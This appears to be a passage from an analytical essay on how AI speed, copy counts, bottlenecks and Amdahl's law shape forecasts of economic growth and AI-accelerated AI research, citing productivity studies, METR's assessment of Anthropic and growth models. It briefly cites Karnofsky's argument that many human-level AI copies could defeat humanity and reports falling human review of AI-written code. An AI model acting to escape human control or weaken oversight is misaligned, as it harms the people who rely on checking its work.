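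Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to track the price of a completed task over time. Zhu multiplied each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for quality. From April 2025 the resulting index rose by 0.31 a year, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the data can't show whether completed tasks became cheaper or more expensive. The main problem was that Zhu had to apply token counts from a later measurement to most of the earlier months.

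On tasks like those in GDPval, falling token prices may hardly matter. One GPT-5 attempt cost about 76 cents, and having an expert check it cost $86. If tokens became ten times cheaper, a firm would save 68 cents per attempt, while halving the expert's checking time would save $43.

### What the tests leave out

The tests give some evidence about speed on complete tasks. GPT-6 Astra took just over 80 hours to work through the 122 tasks on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, or about 39 minutes each. Writing its 5.1 million tokens would take about 26 hours at the model's standard speed. If it ran at that speed, it spent about two thirds of the time on other steps.

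These comparisons provide much less evidence about memory. GDPval tasks can include dozens of files, so a model has to find and combine information. But every task starts afresh, so a model isn't at a disadvantage if it can't remember earlier work, and human professionals can't benefit from knowing the client or having learned from past mistakes. The experts may be much more valuable in their usual jobs than they appear in these comparisons.

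The longest projects in the Remote Labor Index took people more than 100 hours, and Kirgis and colleagues let agents run for six days. Tests this long can show whether an agent can finish a large piece of work, but not whether it could hold a job for a year, with interruptions, changing priorities and several projects at once.

Both benchmarks also exclude work that depends on other people. GDPval leaves out tasks that require conversations, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require a team or contact with the client. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high, the main effect would be that professionals delegate and check tasks instead of doing them.

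Neither benchmark includes physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. A machine that could do every digital task in such an occupation might still leave up to 40% of the job undone.

A GDPval version of the supplier report would put the delivery data in a folder and the manager's preferences in the request. It would test the analyst's reading and writing but leave out the 10 hours of waiting.

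## What limits the gain from fast and tireless work

Those 10 hours of waiting limit how much sooner a machine can finish the supplier report. Even if it does the analyst's 30 hours of active work in half an hour, the report takes 10.5 hours instead of 40, which is only 3.8 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law and the finished report

Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors would speed up computers less than people hoped. If $f$ is the share of the work that speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster it gets, then

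$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

For the report, $f$ is 0.75 and $s$ is 60. Even with unlimited speed, the gain would be only 4, because 10 of the 40 hours would remain. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed, since a machine ten times as fast as the analyst already gives a gain of 3.1.

This assumes that the machine succeeds on its first attempt. With a 16-hour time horizon and a constant failure rate, it would need 3.7 attempts on average. The extra attempts add a little over an hour if failures are obvious. If a person must spend four hours checking each attempt, the checks take almost 15 hours in total. The table counts office hours from nine to five, starting on Monday morning.

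| Who does the 30 hours | Total hours | Gain | Report ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 40 | 1 | Friday, 5 pm |
| Machine, one attempt | 10.5 | 3.8 | Tuesday, 11:30 am |
| Machine, 3.7 attempts, obvious failures | 11.9 | 3.4 | Tuesday, about 1 pm |
| Machine, 3.7 attempts, 4 hours of checking each | 26.7 | 1.5 | Thursday, before noon |

In the last case, doubling the machine's speed would save less than an hour, while halving the time per check would save more than seven.

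The gain is larger for a firm that needs many reports. A person who only checks reports can approve about 2.7 in a 40-hour week (40 divided by 14.8), compared with the analyst's one. The waiting hardly matters here, because the checker can work on other reports in the meantime. If the analyst also started her next report while she waited, she would finish 1.33 a week, and the checker would produce about twice as many. So the same machine lets the firm produce a single urgent report 1.5 times as fast, or two to three times as many reports over time, as long as the manager and the lawyer can keep up with the approvals.

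The result also depends on how much of the job people keep. Leaving out retries and checks, the gain is 7.2 if the machine takes over 35 of the 40 hours, 24 if it takes over 39, and 60 if it takes over all 40. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few hours. Under the strictest definitions, a human-level machine could do the manager's and the lawyer's work too. A firm might still want a person to spend the last hour deciding whether to sign, which would cut the speed-up by more than half.

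### Weak links in an economy

Economists describe the same problem with a production function, a formula that relates the amount of each task done to total output:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i X_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$, the weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and $r$ describes how well one task can replace another. When $r$ is below zero, the tasks complement each other, so more of one helps little without more of the rest. With two tasks weighted $f$ and $1-f$, and $r=-1$, the formula is Amdahl's law.

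The table shows what happens to total output when one of two equally weighted tasks increases and the other stays the same.

| Increase in one task | $r$ close to 0 | $r=-1$ | $r=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 10 times | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1.26 |

At $r=-1$, an unlimited amount of one task only doubles the total. At $r=-3$, it adds 26%, and a tenfold increase achieves nearly all of that gain.

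The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that economic growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Harm may come sooner, because damaging one essential part can be enough to stop a whole system. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help somebody attack the financial system long before it makes the economy grow much faster.

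Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, have applied the idea to the history of the US economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, they find that machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They explain that automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. At 3 points a year, a machine's lead on a task grows by about 80% in 20 years. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for about half of past growth.

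Forecasts based on their model vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from an earlier draft in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In a blog reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. He expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Much of this disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which the formula doesn't predict.

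The weights also describe the current economy. Suppose software makes up 2% of it. With $r=-1$, unlimited free software would make everyone only about 2% richer, which seems too low if people could use the software to automate other work. In the formula, such automation would count as progress on the other tasks and would need a separate estimate.

### Writing more code and shipping a little more software

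Programming is the best place to look for weak links, because AI has greatly sped up one step and records exist for the steps that follow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) was 40% higher with tools that complete lines of code, 140% higher once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% higher with agents that work on their own.

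Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, developers with AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use didn't rise, presumably because people had no more time or money for apps than before.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which corresponds to $r=-3$. If writing code and everything else had equal weight, 180% more code would raise output by about 24%, close to the 30% rise in releases. The estimate comes from the same data, so this match isn't independent support for the formula, but the calculation does show how nearly tripling the output of one task can raise the total only moderately.

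*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI.

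| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months, but AI was probably not the only cause. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Better models may explain part of the later rise, but the study could not separate their effect from that of experience. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the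 simplest version, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times, so the company spent more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the conditions were so favourable.

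Code review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment, and the company sent much of the work to AI reviewers. Pull requests marked as AI-written still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same developers. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss bugs not yet noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

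Public code shows a similar, though less consistent, decline in human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. In the public AI projects of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a median gap of about 8 percentage points between the human review rates of AI-assisted and other pull requests. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Review was much rarer for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, whose rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

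### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Anthropic is an extreme case of adding machine labour. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes ways to track how much AI research AI itself does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, which adds up to the weekly hours of 126,000 full-time employees. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, but it did none of the measured work without people.

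Anthropic's progress has sped up by much less than one might expect from the number of agents. Earlier in 2026, the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. In September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

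METR, an outside evaluator, has since found faster progress after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the effects are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

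Employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. By Amdahl's law, a real 12-fold speed-up would produce a 1.8-fold overall gain if it applied to about 49% of whatever sets the pace of progress. The rest might be waiting for experiments to run, choosing what to try and checking the results. In an online discussion of Anthropic's productivity figures by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant said his product development team could test more ideas in code than before but found good ones about as often.

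Small differences in the share of the pace set by labour have large effects on the speedup required. Anthropic's estimate implied that people would have to work about 40 times as fast to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about 5 times would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, Anthropic's figure would mean that labour sets 51% of the pace, and Redwood's would mean 62.5%. The real models are more complicated, but the example shows why informed people can disagree eightfold about the speedup needed at the same company.

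METR's results are also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The benchmark index that METR used is Anthropic's own and covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real progress. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times.

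A bottleneck can also slow part of a company without stopping the whole. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, but its models still improved faster than before.

### The case against "thinkism"

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. His main example was ageing. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the published research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them requires experiments on living things, which grow and die at their own pace. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a biologist would still have to wait for the mice in its experiments to age.

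Anthropic accepts part of this argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's examples of things that even a self-improving AI could not speed up. Such an AI could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, hold an election before the constitution allows it, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about physical and social limits on what intelligence can achieve.

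The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when they rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Much of the essay is about adoption, which is separate from practical capability. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some skills require feedback from real use, which limits what AI can do even for a willing buyer. A developer of self-driving cars has to test them on real roads to discover rare problems, and can't safely test a million at once.

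They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. If the outcome depends on facts that nobody has yet, more thinking won't supply them. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, since a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. Faster calculation from the same measurements wouldn't extend it at all. The supplier report has a similar limit, because the supplier's survival might depend on a fire next spring or a decision that its bank hasn't made.

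Kaj Sotala reached a more moderate conclusion in a 2017 paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He found real limits to prediction but thought that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. People often predict much less accurately than the available evidence would allow. An analyst who overlooks a warning in a supplier's accounts, for example, has made an avoidable mistake. A machine that always found such warnings would be useful even if it couldn't foresee a fire at the supplier.

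### Ways around a bottleneck

Speeding up one step has limited value while the other steps stay the same, as the sceptics say, but firms can change many of those steps. The colleague who sends the delivery data is slow because she has other work, but the company could give the machine direct access to her database. If this and a simpler approval process cut the waiting from 10 hours to 4, a machine that succeeded on its first attempt would finish the report 8.9 times as fast as the analyst, instead of 3.8 times. Reorganisation takes time, though. The software company needed ten months to double its output, even with generous budgets and a public target. He et al. compare this to the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which paid off only after firms had changed how they worked.

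Automating the checks could help nearly as much. If software could reject every failed version of the supplier report, a person would have to check only the good one. The report would then take about 16 hours instead of 27, and the gain would rise from 1.5 to 2.5. This requires a reliable checker, and the automated judge for the freelance projects was far too lenient. Code is easier to check, which may be why the software company could replace so much human review without an obvious rise in reversed changes.

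Simulation can replace some experiments. If each physical test takes a week and a simulator correctly rules out nine in ten of 100 candidate materials, a laboratory that tests one at a time needs 10 weeks instead of 100. But the simulator has to be accurate enough, because a fast machine with a bad one will reach wrong answers sooner. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can work with an unreliable simulator. An agent has to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts and stores heat. It gets a simulator whose physics may be wrong and the result of one heating experiment, and it can design four more. It also has to say how uncertain its answers are, so an agent that trusts a bad simulator too much loses points.

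Running many projects at once doesn't shorten any of them, but it can yield more results from the same wait. A company with a hundred promising drugs could test them all in the ten years it takes to test one, if it could find enough patients, doctors and money. Fast, tireless AI systems could design all hundred trials and analyse the results as they arrived. But the first result would still take ten years, and if the company needed that result to design a better drug, testing the new drug would take another ten.

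## How speed, hours and numbers enter forecasts of AI's effects

Any forecast of AI's wider effects has to assume how many AI workers there will be and how fast they will work. Forecasters can rarely estimate these numbers directly, so they usually estimate how much computing power will exist and convert that into an amount of labour.

### From computing power to workers

The conversion is a single division:

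$$\text{copies} \times \text{speed} = \frac{\text{available computing power}}{\text{power needed by one copy at human pace}}$$

The result is a number of human-equivalent workers, each doing what one person would do in the same time. Hardware that can run a million copies at human pace might instead run 20,000 copies at 50 times that pace, since both equal a million human-equivalent workers.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, uses this conversion to argue that AI would not have to be superintelligent to threaten humanity. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so a company that has just trained the first human-level system already has the hardware for an enormous workforce. Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ calculations and that one copy needs $10^{14}$ a second. The computing used for training could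 then run copies for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The company could then use its earnings to rent more hardware and run more copies.

These are years of nonstop work, each with nearly 4.8 times as many hours as an employee's year. 300 million of them therefore equal about 1.4 billion employee years. Comparing the number of copies with the number of people leaves out the copies' longer hours.

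The estimate also depends heavily on how much computing one copy needs, which nobody knows because no such system exists yet. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ calculations a second, at least a million times Karnofsky's figure for one copy. If a machine needed that much, the same hardware would provide only about 30 to 300 years of work. But they are very uncertain, and give 80% odds that AI will need between a ten-thousandth of what the brain uses and ten thousand times as much.

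In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated how much work a leading model in 2030 could do with the amount of computing used to train it. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took as much computing as generating about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt estimated that people think at about 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, so GPT-3 could have done about 3,400 years of work at human pace with that computing. He expected training a leading model in 2030 to use about 33,000 times as much. The amount of work would grow much less than that, because part of the extra computing would go into a larger model, which takes more computing to run. The rest would go into more training data, which doesn't affect the computing needed to run the model. His central estimate was 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million, done by a system about five times as fast as a person.

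AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support the scenario of that name, is much more aggressive. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 50 million human workers. It assumes that people think at ten words a second. Under Steinhardt's lower estimate of human thinking speed, the same copies would be 79 times as fast as people. Part of the difference between two forecasts can therefore come from the human thinking speed each one assumes.

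Forecasts of the number of AI workers look more realistic than they did a year ago. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the US think tank FAI in February 2026, predicted that the workforces of leading AI companies would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that most of these workers would be AIs, which don't eat or sleep. Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August are consistent with that growth, though the number of agents is a poor guide to how much they get done.

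### A million slow copies or 20,000 fast ones

Whether a company should prefer many slow copies or a few fast ones depends on how well the work divides. Suppose that research effort is

$$\text{copies}^{0.5} \times \text{speed}$$

With this formula, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work, while quadrupling their speed quadruples progress. A million copies at human pace produce 1,000 units of effort, and 20,000 copies at 50 times human pace produce about 7,070. The company would therefore get about seven times as much research from the same hardware by running fewer, faster copies.

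This assumes that speed takes no extra computation. In practice, chips that run each copy faster produce less in total. Steinhardt's rule of thumb is that making a model $k^2$ times as fast reduces total output by a factor of $k$. At 50 times the speed, $k$ is about 7.1, so the hardware runs about 2,830 copies instead of 20,000. They produce about 2,660 units of effort, which is more than 1,000 but much less than 7,070.

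Under Steinhardt's rule, raising his system's speed from five to 125 times human speed cuts its *total output* to a fifth. Since each copy would be 25 times as fast, the number of copies has to fall by a factor of 125, to 14,400. Steinhardt instead cuts the number of copies to a fifth, which gives 360,000.

The exponent matters even more. The table shows how much research effort the company gains or loses by choosing copies that are 50 times as fast.

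| Exponent on copies | If speed is free | With Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.5 times | 8.6 times |
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.7 | 3.2 times | 0.8 times |
| 1 | No change | 0.14 times |

Under his rule, extra speed helps only if the exponent is below two thirds. At 0.7, the company would do slightly better with a million slow copies.

Today's prices suggest that speed can cost more than this. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for 2.5 times the speed. A company that could afford a million copies in standard mode could afford 200,000 in fast mode, and its research effort would rise from 1,000 to about 1,120. At the sixfold price of the first fast mode, it would have fallen to about 645. (Prices also include profit, so they are only a rough guide to the computing used.)

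The formula also assumes that thinking faster speeds up everything a researcher does. If researchers at human pace spend half their time waiting for experiments, thinking 50 times as fast makes them only about twice as fast overall. The 20,000 fast copies would then produce 277 units, far fewer than the million slow copies would produce. Even with no penalty for running faster, the fast copies would produce more only if waiting took up less than about 12% of a researcher's time.

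The usual growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Only a limited number of researchers can work usefully in parallel at any given time. If that limit were 10,000, the million slow copies would produce only 100 units of effort and the fast ones 5,000.

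Machines may raise the limit on how many workers can usefully tackle one problem, since a new copy can start with everything the others have written down. But copies of one model share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Researchers have barely studied how high the limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

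### Forecasts of growth and discovery

Robin Hanson, an economist, relied most heavily on speed and numbers in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. His workers are emulations of human brains, or ems, with exactly the same skills as the originals. He assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a person to a million times faster, and that a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a person. Ems learn from experience and get tired as people do, but an employer can copy a rested em, use the copy for a few hours and then shut it down or retire it. Employers mostly copy the few hundred people who are best at the work.

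Hanson concludes that the economy would double about every month and that competition would push wages down towards the cost of running an em. This result depends more on cheap copying than on speed. If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a fast em does no more work per dollar than a slow one, so most of the growth comes from having more ems. Factories would also have to multiply almost as fast, which Hanson considers possible.

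Tom Davidson's 2023 model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The model converts computing into AI labour, which helps to design better chips and algorithms, while tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the rest. In this model, an inability to learn on the job would appear only as a need for more computing to train a system that can do the last tasks.

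The length of the transition depends heavily on how much more computing those last tasks need than the first 20%. If effective computing (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows tenfold a year, the transition takes one year when they need ten times as much and four years when they need 10,000 times as much.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model adds investors who decide how much to spend on computing. More computing means more AI workers, which produce more output, and some of that output pays for more computing. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same loop, in which investment makes "AI labour" accumulate. Human labour can't grow this way, because doubling an economy's income doesn't double its population. On its default settings, GATE produces growth of tens of percent a year. Its most important assumption is that enough computing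 can automate any task, including work that needs robots or years of experience in one company.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply grows more than 25-fold each year, through more chips and more efficient models, while human research effort grows by about 4%. At those rates, AI that did 1% as much research as people would overtake them in about 17 months. They accept that experiments and diminishing returns would waste much of this effort, but think enough would remain for a tenfold acceleration. Their conclusion depends mainly on how many years the rapid growth lasts, and on whether a more efficient or more capable model amounts to more researchers.

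In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also expects a tenfold acceleration, with 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. But he assumes a much faster workforce. It consists of millions of copies of an AI that run at 10 to 100 times human speed and can work on their own for days or weeks. He repeated these assumptions in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

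Amodei forecasts a tenfold gain, which seems small for millions of fast experts, because he thinks intelligence has limited returns. Cells and patients respond at their own pace, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and physical limits still apply. By Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work can't speed up, doing the rest 10 times as fast makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and doing it 100 times as fast makes the whole 9.2 times as fast. If 20% can't speed up, the overall gain can't exceed 5, however fast the rest becomes. Amodei's forecast therefore depends more on the share of slow steps than on whether the machines run at 50 or 100 times human speed.

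### When AI speeds up AI research

Growth could be even faster if AI improves the technology it runs on. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman discusses a period in which computing became a million times more productive while the workforce behind it grew 18-fold. Each doubling of the workforce was therefore enough for nearly five doublings of computing performance. Many people see the growth in the workforce as evidence of diminishing returns, but Shulman replies that if AI did the research, each doubling of performance would roughly double the workforce, so AI would supply new researchers far faster than the problems became harder.

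But a larger workforce may have to wait for experiments. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* mentions the prediction in *AI 2027* that one AI system would do the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed. In *AI 2027*, algorithms at that stage improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because computing is limited and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

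Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion* applies the weak-links formula to this limit, with research labour and computing for experiments as the two inputs. With $r=-0.2$, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the inputs have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is $2^{-1/r}$, which is 32 for $r=-0.2$, 4 for $r=-0.5$ and 2 for $r=-1$, so a modest change in $r$ can reduce an intelligence explosion to an ordinary improvement.

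Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to keep accelerating. Their September 2026 paper defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

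$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms} > 1$$

Each term measures how strongly one thing responds to another in percentage terms. They set the first to 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when algorithms become twice as efficient. Research productivity must also double to keep the loop going, so it must rise by at least 15% per index point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest it rises by only about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by just under 50%.

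The conclusion changes if algorithms are improving faster than the paper assumes. It also lists a recent estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic improvements combined. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback is already strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If effort grew tenfold a year while algorithms improved only threefold, the threshold would be about 32%.

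Cunningham and colleagues also discuss how an acceleration could stop early or remain narrow. AI may be especially good at making existing code faster, but code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. An AI that becomes excellent at improving algorithms may improve little at other work, for example because there is too little data to learn from. AI research could then speed up a great deal without much effect on other work.

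In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their estimates very loose and say the most uncertain part is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before fits the view that the feedback is getting stronger. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the finding can't show whether progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

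*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the rest of the economy in its model. Higher output pays for more research, and advances in one field help others. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it doesn't contradict the result for today's AI. Weak links don't prevent explosive growth in the model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the pace of automation is the crucial assumption.

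Forecasts that assume AI will remain poor at learning can give very different dates. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts general AI between 2028 and 2032 that reasons fast but learns slowly. These machines might not find better methods of learning any sooner than people would. Research might not speed up until 2040 to 2050, when the machines have greatly expanded industry and computing.

### Wages when machines can do every job

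In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers the long run, assuming that enough computing can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work.

In this model, speed, hours and memory matter only because they affect how much computing is needed to replace a worker. In the long run, wages approach the value of that computing. If computing worth $10 can do an hour of the analyst's work, no employer has a reason to pay her much more than $10 an hour. Labour's share of income approaches zero, even if wages don't, because the number of people can't grow as fast as the amount of computing. Suppose that people and machines each produce 100 units of output. If the machines'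 output grows to 9,900 and people's stays at 100, labour's share falls from 50% to 1%, even if wages don't change.

Restrepo's result holds only if computing can do all bottleneck work. If one essential job still needed people, the people doing it could demand a growing share of income as everything else became cheaper. His model also doesn't show how long the change would take, because it describes only where wages end up.

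### Running costs, robots and a forecast below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. By this term they mean AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They get the figure by multiplying ten probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition by 2043 | Probability |
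|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
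| Severe depressions do not stop it | 95% |

Running cost makes the most difference. If it were certain to fall far enough, the total would rise to 2.5%. If good robots were also certain, the total would be 4.2%, and if fast learning were certain as well, it would be about 10%.

The recent evidence least favourable to the forecast also concerns running cost. Translating Bun cost about $165,000 and replaced an estimated 5,500 hours of engineers' work, which comes to $30 an hour. That is already close to the forecast's limit of $25, but the figure leaves out Sumner's own time and comes from a single programming job that suited AI unusually well. It doesn't show what an hour of management or nursing by AI would cost.

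They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. The result will be too low if they haven't allowed enough for how meeting some conditions makes others more likely. In a world that already has cheap, fast-learning AI, for example, companies would have far more reason to build chip factories and robots. The strict definition also excludes many ways AI could matter. A system that automated all software research but couldn't cook or lay bricks wouldn't count, although it could set off the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe.

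### The assumptions side by side

Most of these forecasts don't treat working hours and memory as separate assumptions.

| Forecast | Speed and numbers | Hours and memory | Main limits | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Typically 1,000 times human speed, very many copies | Need rest, learn like people | Building factories | Cheap copying |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Human-equivalent workers, from computing | Not separate | Tasks AI can't do yet | Computing needed for the last tasks |
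| GATE | Human-equivalent workers, from computing | Not separate | Investment | Whether computing can automate every task |
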